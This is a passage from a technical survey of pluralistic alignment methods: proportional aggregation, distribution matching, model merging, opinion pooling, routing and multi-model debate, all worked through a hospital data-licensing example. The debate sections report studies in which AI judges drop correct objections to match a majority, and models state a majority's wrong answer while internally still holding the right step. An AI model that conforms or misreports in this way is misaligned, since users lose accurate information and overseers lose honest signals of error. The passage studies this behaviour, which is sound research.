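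The method is less accurate when many experts share a second choice. Suppose the 14 rank the options license, pilot, refuse and the six rank them refuse, pilot, license. Pilot's limit is 0.3, because six experts prefer it to license, although nobody ranks it first. The limits add up to 1.3, and dividing each by that total gives license 54% and pilot and refuse 23% each. Each first choice therefore keeps 77% of its proper share (1/1.3). A builder can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons before training. It can be much lower, since Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method based on comparisons alone can guarantee more than 2/M of each share.

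They also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the six in the last example claimed to rank pilot below license, pilot's limit would drop to zero and refuse would rise from 23% to 30%, which is no more than its proper share. This is useful on a panel whose members know how the advisor will use their answers.

A rule can't both give proportional answers and always choose an answer that beats every rival in a majority vote. "License" beats "refuse" by 14 to 6, so an advisor that always chose the majority winner would never refuse. Kim and colleagues therefore let the builder move between proportional answers and majority winners by multiplying each answer's limit, u, by exp(βu) before dividing by the total. At β = 0, the answers are proportional, and larger values favor the answer with the highest limit. At β = 5, the hospital's advisor would refuse about 5.5% of the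 time.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a randomly chosen one 78% of the time, but it gave some people's first choices no chance of being recommended. People preferred the proportional method's recommendations only 60% of the time, but every first choice kept at least 49% of its share on average across runs. The results were weaker when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions about favorite colors with 1,000 simulated respondents. Even at the most proportional setting, the worst-served group kept only 9% of its share, compared with zero under DPO. On instructions where the simulated groups wanted different levels of expertise, it kept 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence, and the mathematics is more convincing than the language-model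 tests so far.

These objectives all depend on keeping every expert's comparisons rather than a majority vote on each pair. Keeping individual ratings can also help without a new objective. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. DPO on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than DPO on majority votes. That result is only about toxicity, however, and a model can become less toxic without representing more views.

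### Letting the builder set the proportions

A panel's makeup is partly an accident of who was available, and a builder may prefer to choose the proportions openly. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the builder writes down how often each position should appear. Training then maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ base) − (1/η) × KL(positions ‖ target)

The first two terms are ordinary RLHF. The third penalizes the advisor when its mix of positions differs from the target, and a smaller η makes that penalty stronger. In the ideal solution, each position's probability is proportional to

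(its share under RLHF)^(1−α) × (its target share)^α, where α = β/(β + η)

This is a geometric interpolation, a weighted average on a logarithmic scale. Starting from a 50/50 base model, ordinary RLHF at β = 5 gave the hospital 98.6% "license" and 1.4% "refuse". With a 70/30 target and η = 5, α is one half and the result is about 93/7, much closer to the RLHF result than the 84/16 or so that a simple average of the percentages would give. With η = 1, the advisor refuses about 20% of the time, and with η = 0.1, about 29%.

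The extra term also stops strong optimisation from eliminating a position. With η fixed at 1, refusal would stay above 15% however large β became. The method changes only how often each position appears. Among the refusals, training still favours the wordings and arguments that the reward model scores highest, so the builder can keep the proportions without accepting badly argued dissent.

One language model identifies prompts that raise the issue, and another rates each answer's position on a seven-point scale. Answers that take an underrepresented position receive a bonus equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the target share to the current share, divided by η. With η = 1, if refusals should make up 30% of answers but currently make up 10%, each refusal gains ln 3, or about 1.1 points, while each "license" answer loses 0.25.

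The training software calculates the current share across all relevant prompts, because measuring it for each prompt would take too many samples. An advisor could therefore meet a 70/30 target by always recommending the license for patient records and always opposing some other kind of data sharing. Hospitals asking about patient records would then never hear the ethicists' objection.

Dierking and colleagues report only two preliminary runs, both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, they rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a balanced target for another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, so the models moved towards the target without reaching it. On the rewarded value, the preferred side's share rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. Protection therefore seems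 to cover only the issues for which the builder sets a target. No one has yet tested whether it also prevents steerability loss.

### Learning many distributions at once

Spectrum Tuning needs no reward model. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on tasks that have many valid answers, such as survey responses, individual preferences and random draws. They assembled more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources. Each training example contains a task description followed by several answers from the same source in random order, along with any questions they respond to. Only the answers count toward the loss.

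The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit it. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones. For instance, after seeing an ethicist reject two data-sharing proposals over consent, a model trained this way should raise the probability that the same ethicist rejects a third. Training makes a single pass through the data, which limits memorization.

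The researchers compared three versions each of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained model, the developer's instruction-tuned model and one trained with Spectrum Tuning. They first tested how well the models used examples in the prompt to adapt to a particular person or source. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons with the pretrained model and raised it in seven. On tasks not used in Spectrum Tuning, the Spectrum-tuned models were usually about as accurate as the pretrained ones, but their probabilities fitted the answers better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

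In the second test, the models had to reproduce known distributions, including the answers to international opinion surveys. Instruction-tuned models were further from the target than pretrained ones in 20 of 21 comparisons. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did better than pretrained ones in ten, equally well in ten and worse in one. When given only a description, they put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for pretrained models.

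The spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often failed to follow instructions such as "in five words". They seem better suited to predicting how a panel would split than to writing the hospital's advice. Each of the hospital's 20 experts would also need to answer many questions before a model could learn much about them.

### Is random advice any use?

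A single hospital has little use for an answer drawn at random, and this objection applies to every proportional method. If the advisor refuses 30% of the time, two hospitals with identical records and contracts may get opposite recommendations for no reason that either could defend to its patients. Fixing one answer per hospital would make the advisor consistent, but the first draw would still be arbitrary, so the objection holds for a hospital that asks only once.

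Proportions still matter when one advisor serves many users. Suppose 1,000 hospitals ask about similar deals, and there is a 90% chance that the majority is right. If the advisor always says "license", all 1,000 get the right advice when the majority is right and none do when it is wrong. If it answers proportionally, 700 get the right advice in the first case and 300 in the second. The expected number falls from 900 to 660, which is hard to justify unless 1,000 simultaneous mistakes would be far more than ten times as bad as 100. That could be true of re-identification, since each release of records can make others easier to match.

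Proportions also matter when an advisor shapes opinion across many different questions. Dierking and colleagues defend their pooled target on these grounds, arguing that users don't need to get different positions in response to the same request, as long as the positions appear in the right proportions across requests. But advice can differ between hospitals for good reasons rather than by chance, for instance because only some hospitals' consent forms cover commercial research.

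### Rewarding several views in one answer

The agreement calculation assumed that every reply contains a single verdict. An advisor that reports both positions does not leave to chance which one the user sees, and a builder can directly train a model to do this. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for covering a list of reference views in one response.

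The model first learns a fixed format from 16,000 examples: a list of perspectives, each with an explanation, followed by a readable summary. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes several responses to each prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Three things earn points:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, depends on the share of reference views that the response includes.
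- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3, depends on how many of the listed perspectives are distinct.
- **Format**, worth up to 0.2, depends on the correct layout.

A smaller model measures how similar each listed perspective is to each reference view, and matches two only when each is the other's closest match. If the hospital's reference views were the benefit to research, the lack of consent and the risk of re-identification, a response that mentioned the benefit once and the lack of consent twice would match two of the three. Repeating the consent point would not raise the coverage score and would lower the uniqueness score.

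Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept getting longer during training, as the model inflated its coverage score by writing more. But when uniqueness had as much weight as coverage, the coverage measure for questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

On test questions from the same dataset, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27.2 for coverage when prompted for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without that prompt, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with a similar prompt. On OP-Bench, a separate benchmark, the best trained model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 0.337 to 0.428, but prompted GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Training helped small models a great deal, but a builder with access to a stronger model might do as well by asking it for several views.

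The choice of reference views limits what this training can protect. Fu and colleagues used views that a language model generated and people reviewed, and they acknowledge that these may favor majority groups. A hospital's builder could instead use the panel's attributed positions, which would include the ethicists' actual objection. Even then, the coverage reward counts a view held by one expert as much as a view held by 14. To avoid false balance, the builder would have to add a reward for correctly reporting how many experts hold each view.

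## Training a separate model for each field, then merging, averaging or routing

The methods described so far mostly train one model on the whole panel. A builder could instead train a separate model for each field and combine the four models afterwards. Ideally, each model would learn the split of opinion in its own field. Field tags in a single model give much the same separation, but separate models let the builder retrain or remove one field without changing the others.

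Four full copies of a large model take a lot of storage, so builders often train adapters instead. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. The popular LoRA method (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 weights, compared with almost 17 million in the layer.

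The builder then has to get one piece of advice from four models, by merging their weights, averaging their predictions or sending each question to one of them.

### Merging the weights

Model merging usually starts from task vectors, which list the change that fine-tuning made to each weight of the base model. If a weight was 0.50 in the base model and is 0.53 in the ethics model, its entry in the ethics task vector is 0.03. The builder averages the four task vectors, multiplies the average by a coefficient and adds the result to the base model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one field's model. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), merging works because models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay in the same region of low loss, so mixtures of their weights usually work too.

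The average loses information wherever the models changed a weight differently, an effect called interference. With simple averaging, it grows with the number of tasks, as *Model Merging* (2026) warns. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure it at each weight as the variance of the models' changes:

interference = average of the squared changes − (average change)²

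They split this quantity into two parts. Cancellation occurs when models change a weight by similar amounts in opposite directions. Dispersion is the remainder, which includes a large change that one model makes to a weight the others leave alone. With K models, cancellation is (2/K) × m², capped at the total interference, where m is the smaller of the total upward and total downward changes. Two invented weights show the difference between cancellation and dispersion.

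| Changes by law, science, finance, ethics | Average change | Interference | Cancellation | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, −3 | −0.75 | 1.69 | 0 | 1.69 |

In the first row, the ethics model lowers the weight by as much as the other models together raise it, so the merged weight equals its base value. In the second row, merging keeps a quarter of the ethics model's change. Lee and colleagues' default setting also multiplies the average by 1/K, which would leave at most a sixteenth of the change.

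Of 22 merges tested across four model families, fifteen scored about as well as the base model or better, and seven collapsed. A merge of a mathematics model and a coding model, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 49.5% on six tests, compared with 68.0% for the base model. On school mathematics problems, the merged model scored 22.0%, while the two specialists had scored 84.4% and 81.8%.

Whether a merge collapses seems to depend more on how far the specialists have moved from the base model than on whether they moved in opposite directions. A legal and a biomedical model merged harmlessly even though cancellation made up 32% of their interference, while a merge of a mathematics and a finance model collapsed with under 4%. Across all 22 merges, measures of opposing changes were misleading as predictors of collapse. The amount of interference, scaled by the merge settings, was a much better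 predictor, flagging five of the seven collapses and none of the harmless merges. The overall size of the changes separated the collapsed merges from the harmless ones about as well.

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, found a related pattern when they trained models for mathematics, science and code. Merging the mathematics and code models improved both skills. Merging the mathematics and science models made performance in both subjects worse than that of a model trained on that subject alone, with all four merging methods tested. Training on mixed data had the same effect. Mathematics and science training had changed many of the same weights by similar amounts, regardless of direction.

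Training each specialist for longer can also make the merged model worse. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned small T5 models on seven language tasks. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the specialists' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but merged accuracy fell by at least 2.4 points with every method except plain averaging, which was less accurate overall than the others. Longer training hurt merges of LoRA adapters more than merges of fully fine-tuned models. Late in training, the specialists were mostly memorizing a few difficult examples, and merging erased most of what they had memorized.

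Those difficult examples may include dissenting opinions. Horoi and colleagues measure difficulty by the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the label in the data. Suppose the ethics model gives "refuse" 80% and "license" 20%. The answers of the four ethicists who would refuse then each have a difficulty of 0.28, and the fifth ethicist's answer has a difficulty of 1.13. If merging erases the most difficult examples first, the fifth ethicist's view is the most likely to be lost. This is an inference, because Horoi and colleagues tested skills, not opinions.

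#### Would opposed opinions survive?

The same caution applies to all these results, because the studies mostly merge skills. A model can be good at both law and biology, so a merged model could in principle keep all the knowledge in the original models. But a single verdict can't both allow and refuse the same thing. A merge is harmless in Lee and colleagues' sense if it keeps its benchmark scores, but it could still have lost the ethicists' objection.

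No published test seems to merge models that give opposite answers to the same questions. *Personalized Soups* (2023) comes closest, merging models trained on different personal preferences. The merged model satisfied combinations of preferences better than one model trained on all of them, though ordinary RLHF did best on general helpfulness. Satisfying several preferences together is easier than reconciling two incompatible verdicts. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes a left-leaning and a right-leaning model that would suit such a test, but its more neutral third model was made by fine-tuning on separate texts rather than by merging the other two. A builder could also adapt the design of *Will it Merge?* (2026), which merges adapters that each hold a single fact, by giving each adapter one expert's answer instead.

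PRISM, Lee and colleagues' method for repairing merged models, averages the task vectors and then removes the changes that are small relative to the interference. It brought the merged mathematics and coding model back to 67.8%. However, most of the changes it removes come from weights on which the specialists conflict. If the panel's disagreement lies in those weights, PRISM would restore fluent writing by removing the disagreement.

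Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, retrain specialist models before merging them. When they added the task vectors of seven other specialists to an image model that read photographed house numbers, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. They then retrained each of those specialists to keep its own predictions on its own task and match the base model's on the others' tasks. With the retrained versions, accuracy was 94.9%. The method works best when each input clearly belongs to one task. The hospital's question belongs to all four fields, so the ethics model would have to both keep its refusal, because this is an ethics question, and return to the base model's answer, because it is also a finance question.

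### Averaging the predictions

The builder can leave the four models as they are and combine their probabilities. A linear opinion pool takes a weighted average, and a logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its model's weight:

linear: p(answer) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(answer)

logarithmic: p(answer) = Π pᵢ(answer)^wᵢ / Z

The weights w add up to one, and Z rescales the probabilities as before. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places both formulas in one family of averages, with the maximum and the minimum at its extremes.

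Suppose three models each give probabilities of 0.90 for license, 0.09 for pilot and 0.01 for refuse, and the fourth gives 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. With equal weights, the four rules produce very different advice.

| Rule | License | Pilot | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Linear pool | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Minimum | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

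The linear pool keeps the dissent at close to a quarter of the total. The logarithmic pool cuts it to 7% and more than doubles the probability of the pilot, which was no model's top choice. The pilot gains because no model gives it a probability near zero, whereas every other option gets only 1% from at least one model. Taking the minimum strengthens this effect and puts the pilot first, even though every model gave it a low probability. Taking the maximum preserves the dissent, but the result would be the same if 19 models were on one side and one on the other.

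*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a linear pool gives no member a veto. In a logarithmic pool, any member can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, since that makes the whole product zero. If the science and finance models gave refusal no chance, the panel's logarithmically pooled advisor would never refuse, whatever the ethics model predicted. If they gave it 2% each, with ethics at 80% and law at 40%, the advisor would refuse about 15% of the time, and at 0.1% each, about 4%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a model rates refusal as very unlikely or almost impossible, a difference that a model trained on five experts can't estimate well. The linear pool would refuse about 30% of the time in all three cases.

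The logarithmic pool is still a reasonable choice for factual questions. It averages the experts' log odds, which *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets as averaging their evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites research in which the logarithmic pool typically beat the linear pool on real forecasts. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that updating every expert on new evidence and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating, provided the weights add up to one.

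The linear pool lacks this property. Suppose the four models receive evidence that is ten times as likely if refusal is right as if either other option is. With the linear pool, refusal gets 32% if the builder updates each model before pooling, and 75% if the builder pools first. The logarithmic pool gives 45% in either order. This is a good reason to use the logarithmic pool for the risk of re-identification, where evidence can show who was right, but it is less relevant to how heavily to weigh consent against medical research.

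Merging may behave more like the logarithmic pool than the linear one. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) observes that the formula for adding task vectors has the same form as the formula for adding log-probabilities. If the weight changes are small enough that a model's log-probabilities change in proportion to them, averaging the weights should roughly average the log-probabilities. Merging the four field models would then make the dissent less probable and the compromise more probable, much as in the table. This is again an inference, and the collapses show that the approximation can fail badly.

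#### Word by word or answer by answer

The pools above combine complete verdicts. Most software that combines language models instead averages the models' predictions for each next token. This takes much less computation than pooling over every possible answer, which nobody could list, but it gives different results.

Suppose three field models always answer "Yes, license" and the ethics model always answers "No, refuse". A linear pool of whole answers refuses 25% of the time. A token-by-token average also starts with "No" 25% of the time, but all four models then predict the next word, and the three that favor licensing may continue with "objection, license". If they always do, only a quarter of the answers that start with "No" end in refusal, so the overall refusal rate falls to about 6%. Pooling whole answers avoids this because a model that would never start with "No" has no influence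 on how such an answer continues.

Chan and colleagues found a similar problem with products of probabilities. They gave GPT-2, a small and very old model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were probable under both. Compared with multiplying the probabilities of whole answers, multiplying them token by token overrated vague phrases such as "a great guy" and underrated "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author. "A" is a likely next word after either prompt, even when the full answer is not likely after both. Whole-answer scores correlated closely with the model's own probabilities for completions of "My favorite physicist and author is" (0.958), while token-by-token scores hardly did (0.090).

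Their remedy develops many partial answers at once, weights each one to correct for the token-by-token errors, and concentrates on the promising ones. With enough partial answers, the result approaches the true whole-answer pool. Products beat averages in their text-generation tests. Agreement between models was helpful there because the tests rewarded accuracy, but a builder who wants to keep disagreement visible would not want to favor agreement.

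A simpler solution for the hospital is to collect probabilities for three fixed verdicts from each field's model, pool those 12 numbers, and write the explanation in another step. This also avoids a technical obstacle described in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025). Models with different vocabularies divide text into different tokens, so software can't average their next-token predictions directly.

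### Routing the question to one field

A router is a program, often a small model, that reads a question and chooses which model should answer it. Routing works well when the question belongs to one field. If the hospital asks how long the law requires it to keep patient records, the law model should answer, and averaging in the finance model's answer would only add errors.

The licensing question falls under four fields, so the router's choice of model largely determines the advice. The finance model's answer is "license" every time, and the ethics model's answer is "refuse" four times in five. An administrator who asks what a fair price for the records would be will probably reach the finance model, and one who asks whether patients would object will probably reach the ethics model. The wording of the question then determines the advice, and neither administrator learns that a model for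 another field gives a different answer.

A router can choose several models. *Congressional AI* (Ramji, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, proposes adapters for different groups of people and activates the few most relevant to each question. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects 20 adapters per question and merges them, weighted by relevance. About 16% of the pairs of selected adapters pointed in opposed directions overall. But choosing several models only postpones the problem, because the builder still has to merge or average them.

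Another solution is to divide the question so that each model handles the part its field knows best. For example, the builder can use the law model to assess whether the license is lawful, and the science model to assess whether the developer could re-identify patients. But combining these linked judgements runs into the paradoxes identified by List and Pettit and by Dietrich and List.

### A main model that consults the others

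Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, keep the specialists separate and let a larger model read what they write. They fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of these "community models" comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

- In Overton mode, it reads all the comments and summarizes them in one response.
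- In steerable mode, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that.
- In distributional mode, it calculates answer probabilities after reading each comment separately, and a linear pool combines them with weights such as each community's share of the population.

The main model needs no retraining, so it can be a commercial model whose weights the builder can't access. Distributional mode, however, requires the main model's token probabilities.

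In a direct test of routing, the main model received a comment only from the community model that best fitted the question. One task was to judge whether a given value supports or opposes an action. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on "support" and "oppose" cases) for instruction-trained main models that are now old.

| Method | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
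| Main model alone | 51.5% | 80.9% |
| Prompt asking for diverse views | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Routing to one community model | 59.5% | 70.0% |
| Modular Pluralism, steerable mode | 74.4% | 85.7% |

Routing helped the weaker model and harmed the stronger one. A router has to choose a model before any comments are written. Steerable mode also uses a single comment, but the main model chooses it after reading all six, given the value the user asked about.

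In Overton mode, the method improved coverage of relevant values by 27.8% and 50.3% over the strongest alternative for the two main models. Coverage was still low, at about 15% of the listed values with Llama 2 and 29% with ChatGPT. Across the main models tested, only 51.2% of the comments were reflected at all in the final response, and about a third of the sentences contained nothing from the comments. The main model can therefore omit a field's objection from the summary and add claims that no expert made.

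Adding a community is easy. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on texts about Asian or African culture, the system's answers moved 5.2% and 6.7% closer, respectively, to survey responses from countries in those regions, without getting worse for other countries. A hospital could add a patients' model in the same way. But more communities don't always help. Replacing or supplementing the original six models with models for world cultures made the system worse at predicting American survey responses.

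Later tests are less favorable, particularly in the hospital's field. On health questions, *VITAL* (2025) reports that a prompt asking for diverse views consistently covered more values than Modular Pluralism. For steering, prompting and the unmodified model worked best. Modular Pluralism did relatively better in distributional mode. Its community models were trained on news and social media, so they may have lacked medical knowledge. A model trained on real ethicists' answers could do better.

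Several successors to Modular Pluralism drop its trained community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) keeps the three modes but has a language model invent personas and speak for them. This saves training, but an invented ethicist's reasons aren't the panel's, so the result has no more authority than the model that wrote it. *VISPA* (2026) automatically selects and activates the values relevant to a question, and its tests include VITAL's 13,601 health situations. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used reinforcement learning to beat Modular Pluralism at steering, but only where there were labeled examples from the same domain, which Modular Pluralism doesn't need for a new set of questions.

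### Costs, updates and dissent within a field

The designs differ most once the advisor is in use, when a law changes or a board member asks where a recommendation came from.

| Design | Cost per question | Updating one field | Tracing advice to a field | A dissenter inside a field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged weights | One model | Retrain the field, merge again, retest everything | Not possible from the answer | May vanish in training or in the merge |
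| Averaged predictions | Four models | Replace one model | Easy for verdicts, hard for text | Keeps a share if the field's model learned one |
| Routing | A router and one model | Replace one model, check the router | Easy, but shows only one field | Heard only if the router picks that field |
| Main model with consultants | Four models and a longer final answer | Replace one model | Easy if the builder saves the comments | Heard only if the comment and the summary both include the view |

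Adapters reduce storage because all four can share one base model, but averaging still requires four predictions for every token. Merging needs the least compute to run but is the hardest to maintain, because a change to the law model can alter the advisor's answers about ethics. Adding fields may make this worse. In one test of merged adapters in *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026), performance fell with all three merging methods as the number of adapters grew.

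None of these designs protects a minority within a field. Suppose the builder trains each field's model on that field's majority label. The ethics model always refuses and the other three always license, so a linear pool refuses 25% of the time. That is close to the panel's 30%, but all the remaining dissent comes from ethics and concerns consent. The pool has lost the two lawyers' doubt about anonymity and the fifth ethicist's reasons for licensing.

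Training on each expert's own answers only partly solves this. If the law model writes one comment for a main model to summarize, the comment favors refusal 40% of the time. Feng and colleagues measured a 51% chance that a comment is reflected at all in the main model's answer. At that rate, the lawyers' doubt would reach the board in about one answer out of five. A newer main model would probably lose fewer comments, but it can't recover a doubt that was missing from the law model's comment.

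Splitting the panel by field also leaves less training data for each model, so every expert would have to answer 600 questions instead of 150 to give each field's model the roughly 3,000 examples that Skobelev and colleagues' models needed. A builder with a small panel could avoid most of the extra questions by giving the main model the attributed records for each field instead of training any field models. The law record would then list three lawyers in favor of licensing and two against, with both sides' reasons.

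## Panels and debates between models

A builder can prompt language models to play the experts instead of training models on experts' answers. The software asks the hospital's question four times, telling a model to answer first as a lawyer, then as an ethicist, a scientist and a finance specialist. It then counts the votes, either right away or after showing each role the others' answers and letting them debate. The builder can add a patients' representative by writing one more prompt.

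Early forms of this design include *Multi-expert Prompting* (2024) and MedAgents (2024). *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes MedAgents as a group of medical roles that assess a case separately, discuss it over several rounds and converge on a shared decision. Bokov and colleagues tested newer panels, in which one model played every role, on 190 published medical cases. A language model calibrated on physicians' ratings scored the panels' joint reports higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. This doesn't prove the discussion helped, because the joint reports also took more computation. Bokov and colleagues cite a benchmark in which medical systems of this kind were only moderately more accurate than a single model and used over ten times as many tokens.

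They also caution that calling a model a specialist doesn't make it one. All the roles in such a panel share one model's knowledge and mistakes, and their answers may hardly differ. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, sampled up to 64 answers per prompt from small models without assigning roles. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy in mathematics by 10 to 29 points. On open-ended prompts, nearly all the answers meant the same thing, so voting added at most 0.3 points on a ten-point quality scale. Role prompts might make the answers vary more, but the hospital would still get only one model's idea of what an ethicist would say.

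*AI as executive advisor* (Engelland, 2026), from the Thomson Reuters Institute, describes a panel designed to produce disagreement. It has two AI personas, one that reasons like a chief technology officer and one like a chief financial officer. Given news of a $9.5 billion acquisition, the first explained the demand for the target's cooling technology and the second questioned whether the price made sense. Executives are supposed to read both responses and decide for themselves. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in such tools because it sells the AI legal assistant CoCounsel, and it employs the personas' creator, Zafar Khan.

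In the sequel, *Why consensus is not verification* (Engelland, 2026), Khan plans five advisors, covering technology, finance, regulation, workforce and geopolitical risk. He calls the current system "very early", and its two personas run on the same model. The article reports no test of whether executives make better decisions with the advisors. It tells readers that when the advisors agree, "that's your green light". Experiments on debate contradict this advice and support the article's own warning that agreement between models can reflect shared blind spots.

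### How quickly debate removes disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct. Running each program against a full set of tests gave the true answer. The judges first voted blind, then voted again in each of three debate rounds after seeing the other six judges' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. The table covers the 291 items for which every judge gave a usable answer in every round.

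| Round | Unanimous panels | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Almost all the disagreement disappeared in the first debate round, while accuracy barely changed. The disagreement had been a useful sign of errors. In the blind vote, the majority was wrong on 24 items, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 items, and nobody dissented on any of them. Checking the answers with split votes would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

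Shu tested the obvious explanation, that the judges persuaded each other, by repeating the first debate round with different information and comparing the results on 280 items.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| Blind vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Nothing from the other judges, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
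| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the judges to look again, without any contact between them, produced about 80% of the increase. Adding the reasons to the real verdicts contributed only 4.3 points. The displayed verdicts influenced which way the judges moved. In the real debate, 96.3% of changes went towards the majority the judge had seen, compared with 89.5% when the verdicts were random. One judge correctly found a bug, then withdrew the objection because most reviewers had called the code correct.

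A builder might therefore lose dissent without holding a debate at all, simply by adding an "are you sure?" step to each role's prompt.

Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel. A program ran a fifth of the tests on each piece of code, and its result replaced one judge's vote. With seven judges, replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the vote was 4 to 3. Replacing each judge in turn changed the outcome in 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate, always for the better, and in none after it. The eight changes came from two items, so the benefit was small. Still, a builder who wants to check facts should do so before the models debate.

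The 291 items were easier than average because judges' answers were more often unusable on contested items, so more of those items dropped out. One model caused most of these failures, but unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round when that model was excluded. A smaller test on mathematics problems showed a similar rise, from 73.8% to 97.2%.

### Agreement on the surface

A model that changes its answer may still retain the information behind its old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for that information inside four open-weight models, using questions that required an unstated intermediate step. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid.

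Each model first answered alone. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. As the model began its second answer, the researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens to decode its internal activity into words. The score measures how much more often the original intermediate step ("Spain") was among the 100 highest-ranked words than an unrelated country or city was, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. The scores below cover only cases in which the model adopted the majority's wrong answer. The last two columns come from a second version of the test, in which the model could not see its earlier answer.

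| Model | Gave in | Score for original step | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, the original step was clearly still present when the model gave the majority's answer. When the earlier answer was hidden, the step was still present in all four, so the models could work it out again from the question alone. Ni and Zou say this shows a premise the model still represents, not a belief it secretly holds. In exploratory tests, strengthening the original step inside the model brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one. Strengthening an unrelated step did so in 8% and 9% of cases. Strengthening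 the original step had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

This isn't a practical way to recover lost votes because it requires access to a model's internal activity, which providers of commercial models rarely give. It also didn't improve accuracy in the first round when copies of a model debated freely. For all four models, a vote based on the internal readings was no more accurate than the stated vote. A more useful finding for builders is that a small change in the setup can greatly affect how often a model gives in. Hiding its earlier answer made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, although Llama gave in less often. Two panels with the same roles and question could therefore report very different levels of agreement.

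### When to overturn a majority

Sometimes a panel remains split after debate, and the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models, now old, independently answered 1,754 questions from six tests of reasoning and knowledge, then debated for two rounds. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, about one in four. Majority voting was correct on 74.3% of all the questions. Siding with the dissenter on only those 175 questions would have raised that to 84.3%.

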